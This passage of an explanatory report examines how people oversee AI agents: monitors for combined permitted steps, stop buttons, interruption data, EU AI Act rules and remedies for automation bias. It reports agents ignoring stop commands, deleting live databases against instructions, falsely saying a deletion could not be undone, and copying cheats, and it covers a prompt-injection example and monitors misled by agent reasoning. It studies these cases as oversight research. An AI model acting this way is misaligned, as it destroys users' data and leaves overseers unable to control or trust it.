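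A model that doesn't attack hasn't necessarily refused. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios, but the main reason it gave in its reasoning was that an attack would run into practical obstacles. Anthropic's newer models more often rejected the attack as harmful or out of scope. They also suspected more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much they had really improved. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real network.

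All of these were hacking exercises in which the agent was told to attack something, so we can't infer from them how often an agent building a checkout page would do something comparable. But they do show that a director can't learn whether an agent will refuse by asking its opinion beforehand. An agent could condemn hidden fees in a fresh conversation and still add one after 50 failed attempts to reach a revenue target.

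The same gap suggests having a separate copy of the model judge the action. Vaid's reviewing agents similarly rejected cheats that working agents copied. The separate copy needs the relevant facts, since Mythos 5 recognized the harm reliably only once its summary included enough of them. It would probably judge better without seeing the working agent's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would likely have missed a similar incident because the agent's reasoning made its actions look justified. The check in Claude Code already removes the agent's explanations.

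### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Submitting malicious code is plainly wrong, but harm can also come from steps that each look fine. Suppose one payments agent asks to add a fee field to the payment record so that shops can charge for express refunds. Another asks to shorten the checkout page by moving optional lines to the emailed receipt. A third asks to set the default fee to 2% to match a new price list. If the director approves all three, the product will have a hidden fee that nobody asked for and that the director would have refused.

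Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorization failure. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

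Their solution is a monitor that records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's account. Each new file keeps the history of every file used to make it, so the monitor can trace report.csv back to the raw rows. The approval screen shows the user's original limit, the exact action and one sentence describing the combined effect. The screen doesn't show the reviewer whether that effect breaks the limit.

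Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others. Eighty volunteers, 20 per screen, each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's limits.

| What the approval screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
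| Also the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People became a little more suspicious as the screens improved, but they also got better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Their d′, the sensitivity measure used earlier for permission prompts, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the improvements combined.

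Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, first the exact details of the action and then the user's limits and the earlier steps. After statistical adjustment, arranging those facts around the combined effect reduced harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether or not the facts were arranged this way. Half of all requests were harmful, so a director who rarely sees a harmful request would probably do worse.

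The study also assumed that the sentence about the combined effect was correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, and they have not yet tested whether people would notice one. In a separate evaluation without people, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. It did worse against attacks designed to evade it and when part of the record was missing.

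The monitor can also apply a fixed rule and block the action itself. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small open models, each in 120 runs containing an attack. Blocking reduced the number of runs in which the agents carried out forbidden actions from 52 to six for one model and from 58 to seven for the other. It also stopped some legitimate work, and each agent completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The researchers suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and send people the cases where it lacks evidence.

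Much of the monitor's success depended on its record of earlier steps. In tests on 80 cumulative violations, it caught 69 with that record and 16 without it. A monitor for the payments product would need one record covering all the agents, because the steps that led to the hidden fee were split among three of them.

The program would also need a record of what the director had ruled out. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's own limits, the monitor caught only 30 of the 80 violations and raised three times as many false alarms. A program like this could reliably stop the hidden fee only if somebody had written down, before the agents started work, that customers must see every charge before they pay.

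## Can the director stop the agents in time?

If neither the model nor a fixed rule blocks a bad step, the director can still stop the agent. Each agent's window has a stop button, and a law can require one, but the director also has to notice the problem and press the button early enough:

time to notice + time to stop the agent < time until the harm becomes permanent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, reported that she had noticed an agent called OpenClaw deleting her emails but could not stop it from her phone. She had told it to ask before acting. It kept going despite her repeated commands to stop, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended the program there. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, which shortens the record of a long conversation to save space.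 Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* adds that Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well enough that she came to trust it.

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to a cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds. If the director of the payments product spends four minutes of every 24 on each agent, they have a one in six chance of looking at the right window when such a request goes out. Even if they are looking, they may be unable to stop the deletion, because it takes only one request.

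A stop button is more useful when harm builds up gradually. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case in which Claude Code deleted an average of about 470 files a second. At that rate, someone who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost roughly 4,700 files and kept more than 43,000.

### How often people interrupt

The most detailed figures on interruptions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which used two kinds of records. Claude Code sessions show a piece of work from start to finish, but nearly all of that work is programming. The other records, 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, cover more kinds of work, but Anthropic could not link them into sessions. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the records, so an AI model classified them.

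At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

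Anthropic also had the model sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The table gives the most common ones.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To correct it or add technical context | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
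| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| They had changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Users made 32% of their interruptions to correct Claude or add context, so many interruptions had nothing to do with catching a mistake. If that share is the same for experienced users, they stepped in for those reasons in only about 3% of turns.

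Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but says Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. When an agent asks at the right moment, the work pauses before any harm is done, even if the director hasn't noticed the problem.

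A director who waits for an agent to ask questions will make an omission error whenever the agent is confidently wrong. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. The agent may have invented this explanation, but an agent that did guess wrong in this way would not ask first.

### Closer watching or later checking?

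Anthropic suggests that experienced users interrupt Claude more often because they supervise it differently. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic sees the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring Claude.

A less reassuring explanation is that people interrupt more because they no longer check beforehand. Suppose ten turns in every 100 contain a serious mistake. A new user refuses five of these at the permission prompt and interrupts two more, stopping seven in total. An experienced user sees no prompts and interrupts six, some after the damage has started. The experienced user interrupts three times as often but stops fewer mistakes, and stops them later.

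Anthropic's other figures don't settle this. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions can therefore fall while the work improves, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean better oversight. Among customers' agents, people were involved to some degree in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is less practical in long tasks, so people may supervise them in another way or supervise them less. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder work.

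A useful first comparison would be the interruption rate with and without auto-approval. Suppose people never changed how often they interrupted in either mode, and only used auto-approval more, in 40% of sessions instead of 20%. If *a* is their interruption rate with auto-approval and *m* their rate without it, then

0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5%

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%

The solution is *a* = 21% and *m* = 1%, so the change of mode explains the whole rise only if people interrupt 21 times as often with auto-approval as without it. This estimate is rough because it assumes sessions in both modes have the same number of turns. If the real difference is smaller, something else contributed, such as closer watching or harder tasks.

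That comparison would show where the extra interruptions come from but not whether they come in time. To test that, researchers would have to plant mistakes in similar tasks and give the tasks to new and experienced users. They would record how many mistakes each person stopped, whether at a prompt or by interrupting, and how long it took to stop each one. If Anthropic is right, experienced users should stop at least as large a share of the mistakes as new users do, and before the harm is permanent. The researchers should also count interruptions of good work, since a person who interrupts constantly would otherwise get the best score.

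### Longer runs and harder tasks

Anthropic collected these figures before auto mode became Claude Code's default. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's article *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). If an agent used to pause every two minutes, it would now pause every 18, which gives the director fewer occasions to look. The interruptions appear to include permission prompts, so the figure doesn't mean that people press the stop button a ninth as often.

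The median turn in the February study lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat. Some runs now last much longer. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had worked until 5 a.m., producing three sets of code changes. A mistake in the first hour of such a run could affect the next six hours of work.

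The tasks have also become more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation organization METR that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs, not by how long the model runs, and that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent that worked five times as fast as the expert would finish a 27-hour task in about five and a half hours. Another agent might run all night on an easy task because it had to wait for slow tests.

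The 27-hour figure is the length at which half of the tasks fail, so a director cannot assume that any shorter task is safe to hand over. METR's tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, on their own.

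Better agents won't necessarily take less work to stop. METR (2026) warns that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human work. The director can just read the error message if the database agent fails on its first command, but if it fails after five hours, the director may have to work out which of 300 earlier changes caused the problem before knowing whether to stop, repair or restart the move.

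### Reluctance to stop

A director who notices trouble may let the agent continue because so much work has already gone into the task. This is the sunk-cost effect, which Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one of their experiments, people imagined running an airline company that had spent most of a research budget on a new plane when a competitor brought out a better one. Most chose to finish the plane, but few chose to fund it when the company had spent nothing on it.

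Suppose an agent has spent seven hours and $300 on a new refund report worth $500 to the company. It keeps failing, and the director thinks another $100 would give it a 10% chance of success. Continuing would cost $100 and gain $50 on average, so the director should stop the agent, since the $300 is gone either way. If the chance were 40%, it would make sense to continue, however badly the first seven hours had gone.

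Agents may weaken the sunk-cost effect because their work is easy to replace, but a director who has spent an afternoon correcting them can still be reluctant to abandon the work. In Anthropic's study, 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so people do halt unpromising work. That figure doesn't count the runs that people should have halted but didn't.

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, may have waited too long to stop an agent from the company Replit that he was using to build software in July 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that he had complained of unauthorized changes, overwritten code and invented data, but still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day. On the ninth, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database. Sunk costs may have kept him going, but he also had other reasons to continue, since he liked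 the agent's writing and its responses to his ideas.

### Was the deletion permanent?

Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). After the deletion, the agent told him that it could not restore the database. Lemkin seemed to believe it, although The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described how to return an app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. He later found that the rollback worked, according to a post of his quoted by LatestLY.

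So he had the power to undo the harm before he knew he had it. Believing the agent without checking was automation bias, and it could have turned a temporary loss into a permanent one. The mistake is understandable in someone who has just lost a database, which is a good reason to learn how to restore one before an agent starts work.

The same kind of command can be harmless in one system and disastrous in another. PocketOS stored its backups in the same place as its live data, so the agent deleted both. The newest surviving copy was months old, and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported soon afterwards that the company could not fully recover the data. If PocketOS had kept a backup from the previous night somewhere the agent couldn't reach, it would have lost at most a day's records.

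Replit changed its system after Lemkin's case. Fortune (2025) lists automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking live code. The separation helps even if nobody is watching, but rollback helps only if someone notices the damage and knows how to reverse it.

### Limits set in advance

Stops set in advance avoid some of these problems because they don't require the director to notice anything at the time. A run can end when it reaches a budget or time limit, or when it meets a condition that signals something has gone wrong. For example, the database move could pause once 20 copied transactions fail to match the originals. If the agent corrupts ten transactions a minute, it would pause after two minutes, while a director who checks every half hour could find 300 corrupted transactions.

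Each limit protects only against what it measures. A $100 budget prevents an agent from wasting $1,000 overnight, but the deletion at PocketOS would have stayed within almost any budget. A time limit can even cause harm if it stops the database move when some refunds are in the old database and some are in the new one.

With a checkpoint, the agent pauses at intervals so that the director can inspect the work. Suppose each inspection costs *c*, the agent goes wrong *f* times an hour, and every hour that a mistake continues costs *w*. A mistake begins on average halfway between two checkpoints, so if they are *T* hours apart,

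cost per hour = *c* ÷ *T* + *f* × *w* × *T* ÷ 2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c* ÷ (*f* × *w*)). If an inspection costs $10, the agent goes wrong once in ten hours and a mistake wastes $20 an hour, the director should inspect about every 3.2 hours. If the mistake costs $500 an hour because it affects working shops, the best interval is 38 minutes. The formula assumes each inspection finds the mistake, which is optimistic because people miss many silent defects. It also doesn't apply to harm that happens all at once.

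When an action could cause sudden, permanent harm, the agent has to stop for approval before taking it. This needn't take much of the director's time. Anthropic's study classified only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions in a day would need approval for eight. Reading those eight at 30 seconds each would take four minutes, compared with more than eight hours for all 1,000. The difficulty is identifying the eight, since an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will wrongly classify deleting it as reversible.

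Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed don't rely on the agent's judgement for some actions. Engineers at Nuro block commands that delete whole folders. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand.

A limit that exists only in a conversation is weaker because an agent can lose it, as Yue's agent lost the instruction to ask first. The PocketOS agent had been given written rules against destructive actions, but its access key allowed them. Techzine concludes that rules in prompts are not enforceable controls. For the payments product, a database account without permission to delete would be a better safeguard than an instruction not to delete.

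A director who sets a limit on Friday can still decide what the agent does on Sunday without seeing it, because the test for a real decision doesn't require them to be present. Pausing the move after 20 mismatches is a real decision if the director knows what will happen at the pause, can make the agent obey, and would have chosen another number if the facts were different. For example, the director might choose 20 because about a dozen old transactions contain known errors, but would choose 1 if the old records were clean. A director who leaves a default of 20 in place without knowing what it counts has decided much less, although the software will stop the agent just as reliably.

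The decision covers only what the director considered. Choosing 20 settles how many mismatches to tolerate, but not whether the new database is well designed or what to do if all 20 mismatches belong to one shop. The director has to answer those questions when the agent pauses, and by then may be reluctant to abandon the move. It would help to write down on Friday what would justify continuing, such as the agent having explained every mismatch and the old database still working.

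## Is requiring a human decision enough, and what improves it?

The director of the payments product is free to work without a stop button, a pause after 20 mismatches or any human approval. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will soon remove that freedom for "high-risk" AI systems by requiring the companies that make them to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

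### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also have a stop button, or a similar procedure, that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". A button that stopped the agent halfway through the database move would fail this requirement.

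A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 also names automation bias. Companies must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no other psychological bias named in the Act and know of no earlier EU law that names one.

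Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The article will apply from December 2, 2027, to certain uses of AI, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates don't depend on when the standards appear. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

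Most of the payments product would fall outside Article 14 even then. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use, but building a refund page is not a high-risk use, and the Act exempts fraud detection from its credit-scoring category. Article 14 could apply if the company used an AI system to score self-employed shop owners and decide whose refunds it would advance.

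Awareness is a weak requirement, because a provider, the company that makes the system, might try to meet it with a notice telling users not to trust the output too much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the Act requires oversight to be effective, the provider's measures should have to work. But the deployer, the organization that uses the system, controls many of the causes of over-reliance, including workload and training. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the rule that requires this doesn't mention automation bias.

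Automation bias would also be hard to prove. One wrong approval is rarely enough, because a careful person might have made the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check time stamps for signs of inattention. Sometimes people disagree about the right answer. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier take from research on hiring, the provider treats a process as unfair if women's selection rate is below 80% of men's. A system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men fails this test, because the women's rate is 75% of the men's. But the difference is one person, and an overseer could still judge the process fair. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise describes defining "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

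A provider anxious to comply could also make people distrust the system too much, for example by having it express doubt about sound answers. Overseers would then reject more good output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the deployer and the people affected would suffer the consequences of those mistakes, while the provider would have met its obligation.

### When a score is already the decision

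Article 22 of an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions such as consent. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on each result.

The EU's highest court made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give it a "determining role" in granting credit (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The judgment's test, as quoted in the National Law Review, is whether the client "draws strongly"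 on the score. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores, in which a low score almost always led to a refusal. The EU court left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

The ruling in effect separates formal authority from real authority. A bank employee may have the right to grant a loan, but has no real authority if the score determines the decision. It is less clear how a court should measure real authority, because a bank that follows the score in 98 of 100 cases may still have examined every file.

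The ruling concerns decisions about individuals, so it does not affect how the refund page works. It could become relevant if the fraud agent's rules gave each shop owner a score and the company closed accounts whenever the score was high, even if the director approved every closure.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The requirement then lets an agency justify adopting a flawed system by saying that a person will catch its mistakes, and blame that person for the mistakes they miss.

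Suppose the payments company knows that its agents introduce 100 silent defects a year, but releases their work because the director reviews all of it. If the director fixes 39% of the defects, the share that participants fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 61 reach customers. If the company had not relied on the review, it might have tested the agents more thoroughly or kept them away from payments.

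The company might also have used the agents with no review, and then all 100 defects would have reached customers. Green's argument is therefore a weak reason to drop human review, which Green does not propose. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the proposal. This process suits a welfare office better than a small software company, but the company could still ask for the evidence.

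In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias, although participants' own biases still affected their choices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

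Discrimination is especially hard to catch this way because it rarely shows in a single case. People can also add their own bias. Lumbroso describes a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia in which judges departed from identical risk scores differently depending on the defendant's race. The pattern emerged only when researchers analysed many sentences. Gaube and colleagues recommend that someone other than the reviewer of individual outputs look for patterns over days or weeks. In the payments product, each payment that the fraud rules hold back might look suspicious, while a monthly count would show that most of them belong to shops in one neighbourhood.

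In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people who work with automated systems can take the blame for a failure even if they had little control over it. Elish compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the system's reputation. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators made serious mistakes, and they took much of the blame although the panel had misled them.

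The director could be in the same position after approving "python3 setup.py". The log would show the approval, but not that the prompt left out what the script would do. Passi and Singh warn that users become crumple zones when they remain formally accountable but can no longer see how an agent reached its decisions.

### Approval at speed

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, shows how little a human approval can reveal afterwards about what went wrong. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by November 26 the Pentagon had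 not released its findings. In September 2026, Outlook India reported that Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

The 86 seconds is not the time anyone spent on a target, since several people can work at once and planners may have prepared many targets in advance. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. It would be true that a human made the final decision whether someone studied that target carefully but relied on old intelligence, or barely looked at it.

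### What could improve the decision

Mitchell and colleagues list about 20 ways, in six groups, to support people who oversee agents. The table gives examples from each group, with the evidence from people who direct AI agents. Much of the other evidence comes from people who take a single piece of advice from a machine.

| Kind of remedy | Examples | Evidence from people directing AI agents |
|---|---|---|
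| Strategic friction | Writing down one's own answer first; answering a question before approving | Little |
| Decision design | Fewer approvals; reviewing related changes together; automated checks | Direct, but mixed |
| Behavioural monitoring | Timing reviews; planting known errors | Planted errors have served to measure attention, not to improve it |
| Training and exercises | Working without AI; practice in finding faults | Some: people fixed more defects after seeing how earlier work had done |
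| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts, changes of task | Indirect: refusals of dangerous commands were rarer late in sessions |
| Role design | A reviewer who does not gain from approval | Little |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures. They note that some, including breaks, planted errors and separate reviewers, don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time. This is useful because a tired director may not realise they are tired.

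#### Deciding before seeing the answer

If people anchor on the first answer they see, they could write down their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to swap to reduce the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one design, they chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to ask for it.

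Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company guided by user satisfaction would probably remove them.

A later test with professionals, *Who Goes First?* (2022), was less encouraging. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's. Recording an answer did not make them slower overall, so the main drawback was that they rejected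 some good advice.

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose deciding first doubles a director's refusals, from 20% to 40% of bad proposals and from 3% to 6% of good ones. If 100 of every 1,000 proposals are bad, the director stops 20 more bad ones and refuses 27 more good ones. Deciding first is then worthwhile if approving a bad proposal does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as refusing a good one. If only ten in 1,000 are bad, the director stops two more bad proposals and refuses about 30 more good ones, so approving a bad one would have to do about 15 times as much harm as refusing a good one.

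Deciding first is also harder with an agent than with a picture of a meal. If a director had to write their own plan for the database move before reading the agent's, there would be little point in having the agent. They can instead take a few minutes to write down what any acceptable plan has to do, but nobody seems to have tested whether this shorter version works.

#### Explanations

An explanation can help a person check an answer or just make the answer more convincing, and Lumbroso summarizes experiments that show both effects. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Chen and colleagues (2023) found the same problem when people were shown how much each factor had counted towards the answer, which gave them nothing to check. Showing people similar examples improved their decisions. Kim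 and colleagues (2025) found that language models' explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people became more discerning when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason for the mixed results. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Their reliance on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money they could earn. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI much easier than solving the maze. This fits the earlier calculation, in which reading a prompt is worthwhile only if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of reading it.

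If the refund agent reports only "I have handled all currencies correctly", the director has nothing to check. If the report shows a refund of 500 yen next to the bank's record of the same refund, the director can check it in five seconds. Lumbroso has also adopted a rule that every completion report must name what the agent did not verify. The agent could leave something out, but a note such as "not tested with yen" would show the director where to look.

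#### Accountability and separate reviewers

Holding people accountable has reduced automation bias in some experiments. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But accountability had no significant effect in the earlier experiment with professional pilots. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so the experiment may have added little to the accountability they felt.

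What people are accountable for also matters. A director who has to justify every missed deadline is accountable mainly for approving things quickly. Elish's cases show that holding someone accountable for a system they can't control gives them a reason to worry but no way to prevent the harm. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations assign people oversight only if they also give them the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

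Mitchell and colleagues go further and suggest that the person who approves the work should never gain from its approval. The best evidence for this comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), some factories instead had auditors who were randomly assigned, were paid from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

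That is a large effect, but the experiment changed several things at once, so separation alone may achieve less. And the auditors' problem was dishonesty more than inattention. A separate reviewer would help if the director wants the Friday launch so badly that they overlook a defect. A reviewer with no stake in the launch could still miss the defect through automation bias, and the company would have to pay for a second person's time.

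#### Planted errors

Airport screeners search for weapons that almost never appear. To keep them alert, software inserts fake images of guns and bombs into the X-rays of real bags, then shows the screener whether they spotted the fake. The airport can use the results to measure how often each screener spots a weapon.

In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested ways to help people miss fewer rare targets. Several failed, but short bursts of practice worked when targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. People then stayed more willing to report a target when targets became rare again. The practice changed how much evidence they demanded rather than how well they could tell targets from other objects, so they caught more targets but also raised more false alarms.

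Planted errors also help with the problem that approval rates don't show who is paying attention. If the planted defects are about as hard to find as the real ones, they give an estimate of what a reviewer has missed:

estimated number of real defects = real defects found ÷ share of planted defects found

A reviewer who finds half of the planted defects and six real ones has probably missed about six more real ones. This estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If the reviewer found 10 of 20 planted defects, their true detection rate could be from about 27% to 73%, which would put the total number of real defects between 8 and 22.

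Anthropic planted dangerous commands only to measure how many its testers refused, so there is no direct evidence that planted errors make directors more attentive. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed planted errors as a sign that someone needs a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest testing the agents, for example by deleting a file, asking an agent to summarize it and checking whether the agent reports that the file is missing.

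They warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use to rank staff. People might also learn to recognize the planted errors and look only for those. But regulators lack a way to test whether oversight works, and they could use the share of planted errors that overseers catch as a measure.

#### Fewer, larger decisions

It makes sense to demand less attention from a director who has little to spare. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement, and letting the agent finish a piece of work before the director reviews the related changes together. The director could then see that a new fee field, a shorter checkout page and a 2% default belong to one change.

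The evidence from agents is mixed. In Yan's experiment, people who answered 10 prompts did no better than those who answered 18. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than prompts, but nobody has shown that they reject the right ones. Removing prompts frees the director's time, and any improvement depends on how the director uses it. A director who answers 100 prompts a day at 30 seconds each would gain 50 minutes, which they could spend reading two plans for 25 minutes each or running a sixth agent.

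Combining edits into one decision can also hide a bad one. If the director must approve or reject 40 edits together, a bad edit gets less attention than it would alone, and rejecting the group delays 39 good ones. It would be reasonable to group edits that affect each other and to keep anything irreversible separate.

### Would better tools be enough?

Some people think clearer explanations, fuller logs and better screens would give directors what they need, without breaks, rotations or second reviewers.

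Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their remedies are tools. But they argue that explanations still require the attention and critical thinking that long use of AI weakens, and that explanations can be wrong or anchor the overseer's judgment. They also argue that no interface can relieve the fatigue of a long session or make up for an overseer's lack of expertise.

The evidence for tools is stronger than this reply suggests. Claude Code's automated permission check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly approved, and approval screens with more context cut harmful approvals by more than half. There are no comparable results for breaks, rotations or self-monitoring courses among people who direct agents. A company that can adopt only one measure should probably choose a tool.

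But a tool can use only the information it has, and perhaps nobody recorded that the accountant needs an old table. A better screen also won't help if the company pays a bonus for launching on Friday.

### Would well-aligned agents make oversight unnecessary?

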